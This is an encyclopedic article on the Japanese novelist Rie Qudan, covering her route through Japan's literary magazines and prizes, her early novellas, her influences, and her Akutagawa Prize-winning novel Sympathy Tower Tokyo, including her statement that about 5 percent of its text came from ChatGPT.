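# Rie Qudan: the career and work of a Japanese novelist

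## Debut, prizes and publishers, 2021 to 2023

Rie Qudan (九段理江, born 1990) is a Japanese novelist. She made her debut in 2021 with the novella *Bad Music*, and in January 2024 she won the Akutagawa Prize, Japan's best-known award for new or rising literary writers, for her novel *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*. Most readers outside Japan first heard of her when she told the press, on winning, that about 5 percent of the novel came directly from generative AI. The remark spread partly because of the prize, which The Japan Times (2025) called the country's literary kingmaker. Qudan was already known in Japan by then, and each of the three works she published before the novel had won a prize of its own.

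### How a literary career starts in Japan

Literary fiction in Japan usually appears in a magazine before it becomes a book. The five most important literary magazines each belong to a publishing house: *Bungakukai* (Bungeishunju), *Shincho* (Shinchosha), *Gunzo* (Kodansha), *Bungei* (Kawade Shobo Shinsha) and *Subaru* (Shueisha). Beginners usually start their careers by winning a new-writer prize, a contest that a magazine runs for unpublished manuscripts.

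The prize money is small, and the main reward is publication. In May 2025 the five judges of *Gunzo*'s contest picked two winners, an office worker of 29 and a bookshop employee of 30. Each received a certificate and 250,000 yen, according to Kodansha's announcement, *第68回「群像新人文学賞」決定のお知らせ* (2025). The June issue, on sale the same day, carried both stories and the judges' comments. A debut of this kind guarantees little, and many winners of the Bungei Prize, which Kawade has given to new writers since 1962, never gained further literary recognition.

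A new author next needs to publish more stories in magazines, because the Akutagawa Prize takes its candidates from them. Kan Kikuchi, the writer and editor behind Bungeishunju, founded the prize in 1935 in memory of the author Ryunosuke Akutagawa. Under the original rules, reprinted in full in 鳥居 (Torii)'s *文士から実業家へ*, it was for the best work by an unknown or rising writer in any newspaper or magazine, including the small magazines that groups of writers published themselves. Bungeishunju covered the costs, and the winner received a watch and 500 yen.

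The Akutagawa Prize still includes a watch, and the money is now 1 million yen. A foundation, the Society for the Promotion of Japanese Literature (日本文学振興会), runs the prize every January and July. Its report for fiscal 2022, *令和４年度事業報告書*, records that the judges met at four in the afternoon on 20 July 2022 at Shinkiraku, a restaurant in Tokyo's Tsukiji district, and chose a novel by Junko Takase. The report identifies the novel by the magazine issue that carried it, the January *Gunzo*. For the winner of the Naoki Prize, which a separate committee chose at the same place and time, it gives the book's publisher instead. According to Metropolis' *Inside the 2026 Akutagawa & Naoki Prizes* (2026), the Naoki Prize goes to popular fiction, usually longer, while the Akutagawa Prize goes to artistically ambitious short and medium-length work and is known as a gateway to a serious literary career.

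Although the Akutagawa Prize is open to work from "any newspaper or magazine", 26 of the 27 works that won it from July 2014 to January 2024 had appeared in one of the five magazines above: eight in *Bungakukai*, seven in *Gunzo*, six in *Shincho*, four in *Bungei* and one in *Subaru*. A writer without access to these magazines has almost no chance of winning, which is why the new-writer prizes matter so much.

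Public attention is far greater than the size of the magazines would suggest. When the comedian Naoki Matayoshi published his novel *Spark* in *Bungakukai* in 2015, the magazine reprinted an issue for the first time in its history. The novel later won the Akutagawa Prize and sold more than two million copies as a book.

The Akutagawa Prize is for new writers, but *Japan's Prizewinning Books of 2024*, a survey on Nippon.com, explains that candidates may have published before if they are not yet established. Winners have been as young as 19 and as old as 75. There is no fixed waiting time after a debut. Mai Ishizawa won *Gunzo*'s new-writer prize in May 2021 and the Akutagawa Prize about two months later, in July, with the same story, according to *令和4年度宮城県芸術選奨及び同新人賞受賞者一覧表* (2022), a list of artists honoured by her home prefecture, Miyagi. According to the prefecture's list for the following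 year, *令和５年度宮城県芸術選奨及び同新人賞受賞者一覧表* (2023), Atsushi Sato won *Shincho*'s contest in 2017, became a candidate for the Mishima Yukio Prize in 2021, and won the Akutagawa Prize in January 2023. Qudan's path looks more like Sato's, though she won more prizes along the way and waited about half as long.

### Before the debut, and the name

According to her own online profile, Qudan worked as an assistant in a university research office before moving in 2014 to Ishikawa Prefecture, on the Sea of Japan coast. There she taught at a business college in Kanazawa and worked part-time at Oyoyo Shorin, a used-book shop. She made her literary debut in 2021.

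Qudan's surname is a pen name, and she offers several origins for it. One is an apartment building called Parkside Kudan. Another is J. D. Salinger's *Nine Stories*, since the first character of the name, 九, means "nine". She also mentions an album by the singer Yosui Inoue, and a wish to have a Chinese numeral in her name as the novelist Yukio Mishima did (the first character of "Mishima", 三, means "three"). She presents these as competing theories, so it is probably best not to rely on any one of them.

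She is much less playful about the spelling of her name. The standard romanisation of 九段 is "Kudan", and several English-language news outlets used it in January 2024. In the March 2024 issue of *Bungakukai* she wrote that her name in the Latin alphabet is Rie Qudan and that she had no intention of accepting any other spelling. *Akutagawa Prize #170*, a post on a University of Oregon blog about the prize's winners, uses her spelling and connects it with the prize novel. The novel's cover repeats the Japanese title in katakana, the script used mainly for foreign words. With both the name and the title, she seems to care how a word looks as well as how it sounds.

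### The record, prize by prize

*Bad Music*, Qudan's novella about a music teacher, won the 126th Bungakukai new-writer prize in 2021. She started her career in the standard way, by winning a magazine's contest with an unpublished manuscript that the magazine then published. The prize also tied her to Bungeishunju, the publisher that had founded the Akutagawa Prize and would publish all her early work.

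Her second story, *Schoolgirl*, appeared in *Bungakukai* in 2021, the same year as her first. The novella rewrites Osamu Dazai's 1939 story of the same name, and it became a candidate for the 166th Akutagawa Prize, which covered the second half of 2021. Bungeishunju published the book in January 2022, the month the judges met. According to the National Diet Library's record, the book has 172 pages and also contains *Bad Music*, which has not been published as a separate book in Japanese.

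The prize went to *Black Box* by Bunji Sunakawa, a novel that opens with a day in the life of a Tokyo bicycle messenger. *Akutagawa Prize #166*, from the same Oregon blog, reads its first half as a novel of the Covid period and notes that Sunakawa had been publishing since 2016 and had twice been a finalist. Qudan had published only two stories. Hers had been nominated from a magazine owned by Bungeishunju, which founded the prize, while *Black Box* had run in Kodansha's *Gunzo*.

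Later in 2022 *Schoolgirl* was a candidate for the 35th Mishima Yukio Prize, which a foundation linked to Shinchosha awards for new literary work, but again it did not win. Japanese typography uses different brackets for the titles of single stories and books, and Qudan uses the story brackets for the Akutagawa nomination and the book brackets for the Mishima one. If she is being exact, the Akutagawa nomination was for the story alone, while the Mishima judges considered the whole book, including *Bad Music*.

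Qudan received the new artists' award for *Schoolgirl* in the 2023 Art Encouragement Prizes, which the education ministry gives for work across the arts. The Agency for Cultural Affairs administers the prizes, and the magazines have no part in them. Hosei University, one of whose scholars won in the same round, says the 73rd awards were made on 1 March 2023. By then *Schoolgirl* had been on sale for more than a year.

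Her third work, *The Poetry Horse*, a novel about horses and humans, also ran in *Bungakukai*. On 6 November 2023 it won the 45th Noma prize for new writers. The prize, sponsored by the Noma Cultural Foundation, carries a medal and 1 million yen. Kodansha's official announcement, *第76回野間文芸賞／第45回野間文芸新人賞／第61回野間児童文芸賞／第5回野間出版文化賞 受賞者決定のお知らせ* (2023), lists the judges as Yoko Ogawa, Hiromi Kawakami, Genichiro Takahashi, Yu Nagashima and Kazushi Hosaka. All except Takahashi have won the Akutagawa Prize.

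She shared the award with Aki Asahina, and each received the full sum. The announcement lists Asahina's novel as a book from Kawade Shobo Shinsha and Qudan's as a text in the magazine *Bungakukai*, so the Noma judges, unlike those of the Akutagawa Prize, could consider both books and magazine texts. Kodansha, which announces the prize, published neither work.

The Noma prize was the strongest sign yet of Qudan's standing. Her fellow winner Asahina, a practising physician, had also made his debut in 2021. *Akutagawa Prize #171*, another post on the Oregon blog, records that he shared the Akutagawa Prize for the first half of 2024, the round after Qudan won. The two writers the Noma judges chose in November 2023 therefore won consecutive Akutagawa Prizes within the next nine months. One pair of winners is not enough to show that the Noma prize reliably predicts the Akutagawa, and the juries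 overlapped, since Ogawa and Kawakami sat on both.

*The Poetry Horse* seems not to have come out as a book until March 2024, judging by shelf marks in the National Diet Library's catalogue. That was about four months after the Noma prize, and also after the Akutagawa Prize for *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*. The latter novel had meanwhile appeared in *Shincho* and then as a book from a different publisher, Shinchosha.

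| Work | Magazine | Book in Japan | Prizes and nominations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad Music* | *Bungakukai*, 2021 | In the volume *Schoolgirl* | Won the 126th Bungakukai new-writer prize, 2021 |
| *Schoolgirl* | *Bungakukai*, second half of 2021 | Bungeishunju, January 2022 | Candidate for the 166th Akutagawa Prize and the 35th Mishima Yukio Prize, 2022; won the Art Encouragement Prize for new artists, 2023 |
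| *The Poetry Horse* | *Bungakukai*, before November 2023 | Bungeishunju, March 2024 | Won the 45th Noma prize for new writers, 2023 |

### Third novel or fourth?

Because of this publishing history, English-language sources sometimes call *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* her third novel and sometimes her fourth. Penguin, her British publisher, calls it the fourth, counting each text in order of appearance: *Bad Music*, *Schoolgirl*, *The Poetry Horse*, *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*. Kimie Itakura's profile for Nippon.com, *Qudan Rie* (2025), has the same order, although its English version uses the title *Horses that Write Poems* for *The Poetry Horse*.

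*Sympathy Tower Tokyo* can be called Qudan's third work if *Bad Music* and *Schoolgirl* count as one because they share a volume, or if only works available in English count. Asian Review of Books' *“Schoolgirl” and “Sympathy Tower Tokyo” by Rie Qudan* (2025) refers to three of her novels in translation, excluding *The Poetry Horse*, which had no English version. The review also acknowledges that the first two are novellas by length and feel like short stories, so a strict count of her novels could be lower. By the dates of the Japanese books, *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* is only her second, because *The Poetry Horse* was published as a book after it. "Fourth work" is the safest description if her separate short stories are not counted.

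## The three early works and how she writes

Qudan published three works before *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*. Their narrators are, in order, a music teacher, a rich housewife and a horse-racing commentator. Kimie Itakura, in *Qudan Rie*, finds each of Qudan's works markedly different from the others, and Qudan says that every story needs its own style. Her preoccupations change much less than her settings and narrators, which are completely different in each work.

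### *Bad Music*

The narrator of *Bad Music* is a middle school music teacher in her twenties. Her father, a famous composer, named her Sonata, which she quietly resents, since a banker wouldn't call a child Account or Deposit. She also has little faith in her job. According to Rebecca Suter's review essay on the English volume, *Little Idiosyncrasies and Large Language Models*, Sonata's policy is to motivate her pupils no more than she must and to avoid wasting their time on subjects that will not help them in exams, such as her own.

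Two boys get into a fight at school, and Sonata has to sit through a long meeting with their parents. She notices the wrong things, such as how one mother seems to have mastered diaphragmatic breathing. While the injured boy's mother describes what happened, Sonata smiles without knowing it, and the woman takes offence. That night Sonata reads on Wikipedia that people in the Middle Ages took smiling in public for a form of madness, and by the end of the search she has enrolled in a class on controlling one's face. Later, on a Zoom call with her roommate Sae, a successful abstract painter, Sonata forgets that the camera is on and does her facial exercises. Sae, who is confiding in her, sees a broad grin.

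Sae is the one person Sonata is close to, and their friendship survives the grin. Gazebo Books, which publishes the English volume, treats the two women's correspondence as central and says that through it Sonata discovers how far art can go beyond acceptable behaviour. Sonata is also plotting something "perverse enough to risk her job", which the publisher does not reveal. Asian Review of Books reports that her intervention in the boys' fight tears her class apart but seems to revive her sense of herself as a musician. The comedy is fairly dark, since she benefits from what harms the school.

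Much of the comedy comes from official language. The head of faculty corrects Sonata whenever she says "the music room" or uses the injured boy's name, because he wants her to say "the scene" and "the victim". As the meeting drags on, she starts to rap in her head, using the words the others keep repeating. She is worrying about her train home by the time her boss interrupts. The rhymes in the English version are the translator's, so they are poor evidence of how the Japanese sounds. But turning the vocabulary of a school inquiry into a rap was Qudan's idea, and she was already doing it in her first published work.

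### *Schoolgirl* and Dazai's story

The two main characters in *Schoolgirl* are unnamed. The mother, who narrates, is a wealthy housewife whose husband is always away on business. Her daughter is 14 and has a YouTube channel called Awakenings, where she talks about the climate crisis and complains about life with her mother. Qudan presents the videos as transcripts.

The mother and daughter communicate badly, despite having plenty of devices. The mother texts her daughter in the next room to say that dinner is ready. When they argue, the daughter switches to English, which her mother can't follow. The smart speaker doesn't respond to the girl's voice in either language, so she has to ask her mother to turn on the television. Because the mother grew up with violence, she has set a daily reminder on her phone not to hit her child.

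The plot covers a single day. The mother visits a psychologist, whom she first consulted because she feared that her daughter's vegetarianism was a sign of mental illness. The psychologist advises her to spend the whole day behaving like a 14-year-old girl to understand one. She finds the psychologist and the advice unbearable, but follows the advice anyway, and stays in character when she meets her lover at a hotel that afternoon.

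Dazai's 1939 story also covers one day. A schoolgirl who lives alone with her mother talks to herself from when she wakes up until she goes to bed. The story first appeared in *Bungakukai*, the magazine that published Qudan's version 82 years later, and the novelist Yasunari Kawabata praised it lavishly. A young woman's diary helped Dazai with the voice. Shizu Ariake kept it for a little over three months in 1938 and posted it to him, and he based the story on it, according to *幸福は一夜おくれて来る*, a Rikkyo University paper on the story.

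On her profile page Qudan calls her version a *honkadori*, a term from classical Japanese poetry for a new poem that openly borrows part of a well-known older one. The endings best show what she borrowed and what she changed. In the last sentences of Dazai's story the girl speaks to an unidentified "you", and since the whole text is a monologue, nobody replies. In Qudan's story the daughter tiptoes into her mother's bedroom at night and asks who that "you" might be. Neither of them knows, and they agree to talk about it again in the morning. Qudan keeps the girl, the mother, the day that ends at bedtime and the unanswered question, but she gives the daughter someone to talk to and makes the mother the narrator.

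*Adolescent anxieties* (2026), a Spectator Australia review of a new English translation of Dazai, describes how he put his own existential crises into a schoolgirl's private thoughts. Qudan's schoolgirl instead broadcasts her thoughts, though it is not clear that anyone is listening, because the transcripts leave out the viewers' comments.

A copy of Dazai's book also appears in the plot. The daughter, who in the National Diet Library's summary calls novels an enemy of the real world, finds it in her mother's closet. The card at the back shows that her mother borrowed it 12 times before keeping it. The girl complains about the book on her channel but keeps rereading it. Asian Review of Books concludes that the "schoolgirl" of the title is Dazai's book rather than the daughter. The title could also refer to the mother, who spends the day pretending to be 14. Her pretending may be a joke about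 Dazai, who was 29 when he published a story in a schoolgirl's voice.

Suter sees Dazai's story as an alternative to digital media that brings mother and daughter together in a way AI and YouTube cannot. This fits the last scene, where they talk face to face, but it fits the rest less well, because the girl works out what she thinks of Dazai by making videos about him. Without the channel, she might have had nothing to ask her mother. The ending also leaves much unsettled. Suter reads it as the start of a deeper connection, while the reviewer in Asian Review of Books finds that both novellas stop when the reader wants to know what happens next.

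### *The Poetry Horse*

*The Poetry Horse* covers far more time. According to the Japanese edition's blurb, the story starts in prehistory, when a voice orders a human being to get on a horse for the first time. Horses then make people what they are by letting them travel as far as they like, until people start to imagine that they are the only intelligent animals. The present-day narrator is a horse-racing commentator who loves a mare named *Shi o kaku uma*, the book's Japanese title. To get closer to her and repair relations between the two species, the narrator visits a man who is "every stallion that has ever existed".

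The names of famous racehorses and passages of racing commentary recur throughout the book. Other names matter too. The poet and critic Shuhei Yamazaki, who reviewed the magazine version in June 2023, was struck by the proper names that Qudan puts in bold type. One is Nobita Nobi, the schoolboy in the manga *Doraemon*, which reminded Yamazaki of his earliest reading. Another is Emily Dickinson, whose name appears in three slightly different Japanese spellings, as it has varied between translators and periods. Yamazaki points out that there was only one Dickinson and that the differences come from the people who receive her name. The subject suits Qudan, who accepts only one spelling of her own name.

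The title works in a similar way. Qudan spells it in hiragana, which gives a word's sound without fixing its meaning, so *shi* can mean "death" as well as "poem". Both English titles keep only the poetry meaning. The pun may well be deliberate, since she said in World Literature Today's *Both Freed and Constrained by Words* that she has written several novels about death.

Yamazaki called the work outstandingly entertaining and had no reservations. But he gave Qudan only one paragraph of his monthly column and spent nearly all of it on the names, so his review is good evidence of what the prose is like to read and little evidence of whether the plot holds together. The English-language critics who reviewed her other books in 2025 had no translation of this one, so it has the least criticism in English of the three early works, though it is the most ambitious.

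### Her account of her method

Qudan gave her fullest explanations of how she works in 2025, in interviews about the translations of *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*. Her first two novellas had come out about four years earlier.

She told Nippon.com that she never thinks much about the plot in advance. She starts writing and connects the story to her own life as she goes. But she cannot settle into the work until she knows which style suits the story, so she has certain words and phrases in her head before she begins. For *The Poetry Horse*, she woke from a nap with the words of the title in her mind, wanted to use them, and did a lot of research on many subjects, including horse racing. For *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, the phrase was "the return of the Tower of Babel".

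*Schoolgirl* is a less obvious fit. By her own account, she began with the concept of updating Dazai's story for 2022. Rewriting a well-known story gave her part of the plan from the start, including the single day and the girl with her mother. Both early novellas are compact, and Asian Review of Books notes that each centres on one incident. The library book in the closet leads neatly to the conversation at bedtime. This doesn't prove that she planned it, because revision can produce the same result. *The Poetry Horse*, which runs from prehistory to the modern racetrack, looks more like a book that grew out of a phrase.

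Her memory of how a book began may not be exact either. She told Nippon.com that when she started *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* she knew only that it would be about architecture and language, but she told World Literature Today that she had first expected to write about criminal justice.

Working without a plan can leave novels unfinished, and Qudan seems to know this. At a book launch in Ho Chi Minh City in November 2025, someone asked her how to finish a novel. In *Rising early, moving quickly*, she recalls answering that a pile of half-written novels is not in itself a waste of time, and adds that she was partly reassuring herself.

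Qudan listens to everything from classical music to hip-hop and says that rhythm is as vital in writing as in music. She asked her English translator, Jesse Kirkwood, to put the rhythm first even if some of the meaning got lost. Her 2021 works already show this interest. Sonata raps, and the mother in *Schoolgirl* hears her daughter's short phrases as falling rain. The daughter says that Dazai's punctuation makes her feel as if she were in a car that brakes at every intersection. Asian Review of Books makes a similar but milder complaint about Qudan's own prose, finding it close to staccato at times, at least in translation.

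She also believes that her style has changed as exercise has made her body leaner, though this can't be tested by reading her work.

### Mishima, Dazai and the other models

The idea of going to the gym came from Mishima, who took up serious bodybuilding at 30. Qudan names him as her greatest influence and told World Literature Today that he was the first author to teach her that words have a beauty beyond their usefulness. She first encountered him at 14, in a video of his 1969 debate with left-wing students at the University of Tokyo, and says she still hears his voice whenever she rereads his novels.

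In September 2025 she chose five Japanese novels of the twentieth century for English-speaking readers, hoping to show them both the beauty and the strangeness of Japan. In her interview with Kahrs, in *The Best 20th Century Japanese Novels*, she gave these reasons:

| Novel | Why she chose it |
|---|---|
| Jun'ichiro Tanizaki, *A Portrait of Shunkin* (1933) | The bond between a blind woman and her devoted servant, in a world beyond the visual that only a novel can render |
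| Osamu Dazai, *No Longer Human* (1948) | It makes readers think that they could write something too |
| Yukio Mishima, *The Temple of the Golden Pavilion* (1956) | It changed the course of her life when she read it at 14 |
| Kobo Abe, *The Box Man* (1973) | It comforted her as a student to find that fiction has room for deranged thoughts |
| Haruki Murakami, *The Wind-Up Bird Chronicle* (1994) | It reminds her that the darker sides of humanity are connected to her own life |

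She said that if she could name only one, it would be Dazai's. She was recommending books, not ranking her influences, so this does not contradict what she says about Mishima. But Dazai's influence is also easier to see in her early work than Mishima's. *Schoolgirl* takes its title, time frame and last question from Dazai. The evidence for Mishima's influence on the first three works is almost entirely her own word. The only specific influence of his that she describes is that of *The Temple of the Golden Pavilion* on a later work, *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*. She reread *The Box Man* only after her Italian editor told her that her work resembled Abe's.

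All five novelists on her list are men, but critics tend to compare her with women writing now. Asian Review of Books compares her with Yoko Ogawa and Hiroko Oyamada because of the slightly unreal atmosphere in her fiction. Suter groups her with Sayaka Murata, Kikuko Tsumura and Natsuko Imamura, who also write about people who do not fit into ordinary Japanese life.

### How different are the works?

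Each of the three early works borrows a different kind of speech: rap in *Bad Music*, a video monologue in *Schoolgirl*, and racing commentary in *The Poetry Horse*. This partly supports Qudan's claim that every story gets its own language. But all three are performances in which someone talks to an audience that does not answer or, in Sonata's case, cannot hear. Qudan's characters are better at this than at conversation. They also worry about what to call things, such as a classroom, a poet or a horse.

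The *Asian Review of Books* reviewer goes further and hears one distinct voice in the two novellas and *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*. Haydn Trowell translated the novellas and Kirkwood the novel, so the reviewer reasons that the voice must come from the original Japanese. The argument is fair, but it leaves out *The Poetry Horse*, the work most likely to test it.

Suter thinks Qudan's attention to AI and digital technology sets her apart from her contemporaries. Digital technology is present in Qudan's work from the beginning, but AI has a smaller role than it seems to in hindsight from 2025. Suter counts artificial intelligence among the themes of *Bad Music*, but her main examples from it are a Wikipedia search and a video call. She ends by contrasting the characters of *Bad Music* and *Schoolgirl* with the "robotic conventions of large language model logic", although Qudan published both novellas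 in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. The AI in *Schoolgirl* is a household voice assistant that the lonely mother talks to and the daughter can't make work. Suter gives better reasons for preferring the early novellas. She finds them more fluid than *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, which at times reads to her like a philosophy essay.

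## Sympathy Tower Tokyo and the Akutagawa Prize

*Sympathy Tower Tokyo* is a short novel about a luxury prison in central Tokyo and the architect who designs it. Qudan told World Literature Today that she had expected to write about criminal justice, but the book became one about language after she chose an architect as her protagonist and started reading books by architects. *Shincho* published the novel in the second half of 2023, and Shinchosha released it as a book in 2024. It also appeared in the March 2024 issue of *Bungei Shunju*, the general monthly of her earlier publisher, Bungeishunju.

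### How the novel began

Qudan started the novel in about 2023, when ChatGPT was making headlines. According to *Qudan Rie*, she felt uncertain about her future as a writer and asked the chatbot how to recover when she was feeling down. She was impressed by the reply and compared it to a psychiatrist's advice column. But the more she used ChatGPT, the more she noticed how its answers differed from a real conversation, and she wondered whether she could express her discomfort in a novel.

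She also consulted it about the prison. Glynne Walley, who summarises Qudan's interview with the broadcaster NHK in *Akutagawa Prize #170*, reports that she asked for prison names in keeping with present-day values. "Sympathy Tower" was not among the suggestions, but they contained so much katakana that she made the script a theme of the book.

Qudan also drew on her own experience as a writer. She told World Literature Today that since becoming a professional writer in 2021, she had felt a gap between her private feelings and what she said in public as an author. She usually felt pressure to say the right thing, and called this a prison of language. Sara, the architect in the novel, has some of the same conflicts. This may be why a book about prisons could also become a book about words.

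The novel also refers to Mishima's *The Temple of the Golden Pavilion*, in which a young man decides he must burn down a famous temple. Yasui (2024), in *ほんばこ*, a reading newsletter from Imabari Nishi High School, points out that Qudan reverses this by having a building go up, although there are hints that it will eventually collapse.

### The story

In the novel, Tokyo holds the Olympics in 2020 despite the pandemic, in a stadium designed by the architect Zaha Hadid. In reality, the government dropped Hadid's design in 2015 and replaced it with a cheaper one by Kengo Kuma, and the Games took place in 2021.

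Hadid's stadium inspires a social theorist, Masaki Seto, to rethink crime. He believes criminals are victims of the conditions they grew up in, and he wants to start by renaming them *homo miserabilis*, people who deserve sympathy. Those who have had stable homes and enough money, and so have never broken the law, are *homo felix*. Seto's ideas spread quickly, and the authorities plan to put them into practice by building a prison tower in the Shinjuku Gyoen garden, close to the stadium.

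Sara Machina, who is in her late thirties and runs a small architecture firm, is invited to bid for the job in 2026. She loves Hadid's stadium but cannot feel tolerant towards criminals. Her chapters are mostly monologues, in which she keeps stopping to check whether she is allowed to use a word. She calls the voice that stops her a censor. She also puts questions to a chatbot called AI-built, which is programmed to answer in the least offensive language possible. Walley suggests that Sara's censor comes from years of anticipating such a machine's objections. He connects this with her surname, which appears in the Latin alphabet, as "Machina", only late in the book.

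A man Sara knew and liked once raped her, and because she liked him she could not get anyone in authority to call it rape. She therefore wants the language to change, even though she dislikes much of the new vocabulary.

The middle of *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* focuses on Takuto Tojo, who is 15 years younger than Sara and works in a luxury boutique. Sara saw him through the window and went in to talk to him. While Sara tries to find the correct word, Takuto listens for whether the speaker believes it. In one scene he wakes up in her hotel room and listens to her sketching and talking on the phone. He has noticed how often she says "should" and "shouldn't", and that she completely believes what she is saying. His mother used to tell him that he should not have been born, but she never sounded as if she meant it. When she called his father trash, Takuto looked up the word. In Jesse Kirkwood's translation,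 he explains that it once meant fallen leaves, and he has thought of his father as leaves ever since.

The 71-storey tower opens in 2030. The residents choose their own clothes, drink coffee, read and watch films, but they have no social media. Nobody has chosen to leave, even after finishing their sentence. Takuto has joined the staff and moved his abusive mother in. Outside there are protests and a bomb threat, and Sara, under attack online, has left architecture.

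An American journalist, Max Klein, arrives to write about the tower and interview Sara. He enjoys being offensive, and social media users have labelled him a racist. He attacks how comfortably the prisoners live and asks whether the Japanese have built their whole language to lie. Walley considers the foreigner who criticises Japan a cliché of Japanese fiction. He also notes that Qudan dwells on Klein's ugliness and smell, perhaps to undercut Klein's criticisms. In the last scene, Sara stands rigid in front of the tower, like a smaller tower herself. A man sets her in concrete, and onlookers say "Ecce homo", Pontius Pilate's words when he showed Jesus to the crowd.

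### One tower, two names

The tower's official name is "Sympathy Tower Tokyo", English words that the Japanese text writes in katakana. Takuto finds the name hideously lame. He suggests *Tokyo-to Dojo-to* (東京都同情塔), which is written in Chinese characters, means roughly the same thing and sounds much better. Its two halves almost rhyme because the pronunciations of their last characters, 都 ("metropolis") and 塔 ("tower"), differ only in vowel length.

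The Japanese name is also easier to question. A reader can break 同情塔 into "same", "feeling" and "tower". The first two characters form *dojo*, an ordinary word for sympathy that can also mean pity, so the reader may wonder who is pitying whom and whether a violent criminal deserves it. Yasui notes that human rights education in Japan treats *dojo* with suspicion, and refers to the declaration of the Suiheisha, a movement against discrimination towards Japan's former outcaste communities. The katakana name is harder to object to because it gives only the sound of an English word, which readers may only half understand.

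Sara sees this happening everywhere. In her design for a hall, she once called the gender-neutral toilets *zenseibetsu toire*, using the Japanese for "all genders", and someone changed it to *jendaresu toire*, from the English "genderless". The original name was not offensive, so the change made the sign no kinder. *Tokyo Sympathy Tower*, an April 2024 article on Nippon.com, quotes a passage from the novel in which Sara thinks that people use a foreign word when they are unsure what to do, and that this often settles the matter.

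Accounts of the plot differ on who invents the tower's English name. According to *Tokyo Sympathy Tower*, Sara thinks of it in a flash of inspiration and accepts writing it in katakana because that is the fashion. Walley writes that the government chooses it and Sara hates it. Both accounts credit Takuto with the Japanese name. Walley's version fits better with *Qudan Rie*, where Sara has reservations about the English name while working on the project.

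In the novel, the public adopts Takuto's name for the tower. Walley compares the book's treatment of words with the work of Akira Yanabu, who argued that new Japanese terms for Western ideas caught on in the Meiji era (1868 to 1912) more because they were vague than because they were accurate. The comparison fits the officials, but the tower's neighbours drop the vague name for one they understand, which is the opposite of what Yanabu described.

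The novel opens by comparing the building to the Tower of Babel. In the Bible, people build the tower first, and God then confuses their languages. Walley thinks Qudan reverses the order, so that people misuse words until everyone is talking to themselves, and the tower is the result. But the first lines also include a prediction that building the tower will throw the language into disorder, so the tower seems to be both a result and a cause of the damage to language.

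Walley is uneasy about Sara's fear for the Japanese people if they give up Japanese words, and points out that equating a nation with a pure language is an old idea. Qudan is much calmer than Sara. She told World Literature Today that most new apartment buildings have katakana names, few people still resist the script, and using it has come to feel more "Japanese". She does take the prison seriously as a possibility. In February 2024, after the novel came out, she read in a newspaper that the justice ministry would have all prisoners addressed by surname with the polite ending *-san*.

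### The 170th prize

On 17 January 2024 the judges gave *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* the 170th Akutagawa Prize, for the second half of 2023. It was Qudan's second nomination, after *Schoolgirl*. There were four other candidates, whose publishers' synopses a member of a language-learning forum copied into a thread called *The Akutagawa Prize Reading Challenge*:

| Candidate | Work | Subject |
|---|---|---|
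| Jose Ando | *Meisaishoku no otoko* (迷彩色の男) | An attack on a 26-year-old man at a Tokyo cruising spot, and the man in camouflage colours behind it |
| Megumi Kawano | *Blue* | A school drama club's version of *The Little Mermaid*, and a transgender student who later refuses to play the lead again |
| Chito Kosagawa | *Saru no taikanshiki* (猿の戴冠式) | A recluse who bonds with a bonobo that humans once trained in language |
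| Mina Miki | *Aisuneruwaizen* (アイスネルワイゼン) | A piano teacher of 32 whose work and love life are both going badly |

Kosagawa won the 175th prize two and a half years later, in July 2026, with another work, according to 好書好日's *第175回芥川賞に小砂川チト「ゾンビ回収婦」* (2026).

The synopsis of Qudan's novel that the member posted in the same thread the day before the award ends by calling it a book of prophecy for the age of generative AI. The publisher was therefore already using the novel's connection to AI to promote it before Qudan said anything about using AI herself. Readers of the synopsis would have expected a book about AI, but they would have had no reason to suspect that a chatbot had supplied any of the sentences.

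The Daily Beast's *Novelist Scoops Literary Prize* reports that the novelist Shuichi Yoshida, one of the judges, called the book flawless. Inquirer's *Japan literary star not ashamed to use ChatGPT*, an AFP story, quotes a judge who found it "almost flawless" and "universally enjoyable". The difference may only be one of translation. The praise is for the book's craft and broad appeal, and doesn't mention Qudan's ideas about crime or language. According to South China Morning Post's *Japan author sparks debate after revealing she used AI in book*, Yoshida also said that AI hardly came up when the judges discussed the novel, and that they may have seen it as just another character.

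Another judge, the novelist Keiichiro Hirano, publicly defended the book after the award. Neither he nor Yoshida described the vote in these remarks, so they are poor evidence of how far the other judges agreed. Some admirers went further than Yoshida and found the novel full of social criticism. Qudan replied in *Bungei Shunju* that she had not consciously set out to write a critical novel. Yasui doesn't quite believe her, and finds criticism of society throughout the novel. He rejects an Amazon reviewer's view that it satirizes excessive tolerance. He sees the comfortable tower as a polite way of isolating people, and the question for him is whether that can count as including them in society.

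On 7 March, the governor of Saitama, the prefecture where Qudan was born, gave her its "Most Attractive Player" award in a 15-minute ceremony. Her Akutagawa Prize had brought smiles and emotion to residents, according to the prefecture's announcement.

### The five percent remark

At the press conference on the evening of the award, Qudan said she had made full use of generative AI such as ChatGPT, and that probably about 5 percent of the text came directly from it. She added that she wanted to keep working well with AI while expressing her creativity.

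Foreign news outlets reported this within days, and some made it sound as if the chatbot had been a co-author. The Japan Times wrote on 19 January that artificial intelligence had won part of the prize. AFP described ChatGPT as "penning" 5 percent of the novel. The Daily Beast called the chatbot an unusual ghostwriter and suggested that the news might embarrass the judges. The figure matched what Qudan had said, but most readers abroad could not see where the sentences appeared in the book because there was no English translation yet.

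Qudan tried to correct the impression in the March issue of *Bungei Shunju*. *Tokyo Sympathy Tower* reports her explanation that the scenes with generative AI needed an AI's own words, and that the novel's idea, its characters, and the prose and dialogue elsewhere were original. In July 2025 she told Nippon.com that she had used her exchanges with ChatGPT only as material for the chatbot's answers to Sara, and that she had made up the 5 percent figure on the spot. Interviewers had been asking her about it for more than a year, and she agreed to write *Shadow Rain* partly because she had been unable to answer them well.

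Qudan's explanations leave it somewhat unclear how much of the book's text came from ChatGPT. The Japan Times reported in 2025 that she took all of the chatbot's lines from ChatGPT, and that they made up about 5 percent of the book. According to Walley's summary of the NHK interview, she modeled the chatbot's voice on ChatGPT's replies to similar questions and only occasionally copied them word for word. If Walley is right, the copied text makes up less of the book than the chatbot's lines do. The 5 percent figure is best treated as an estimate.

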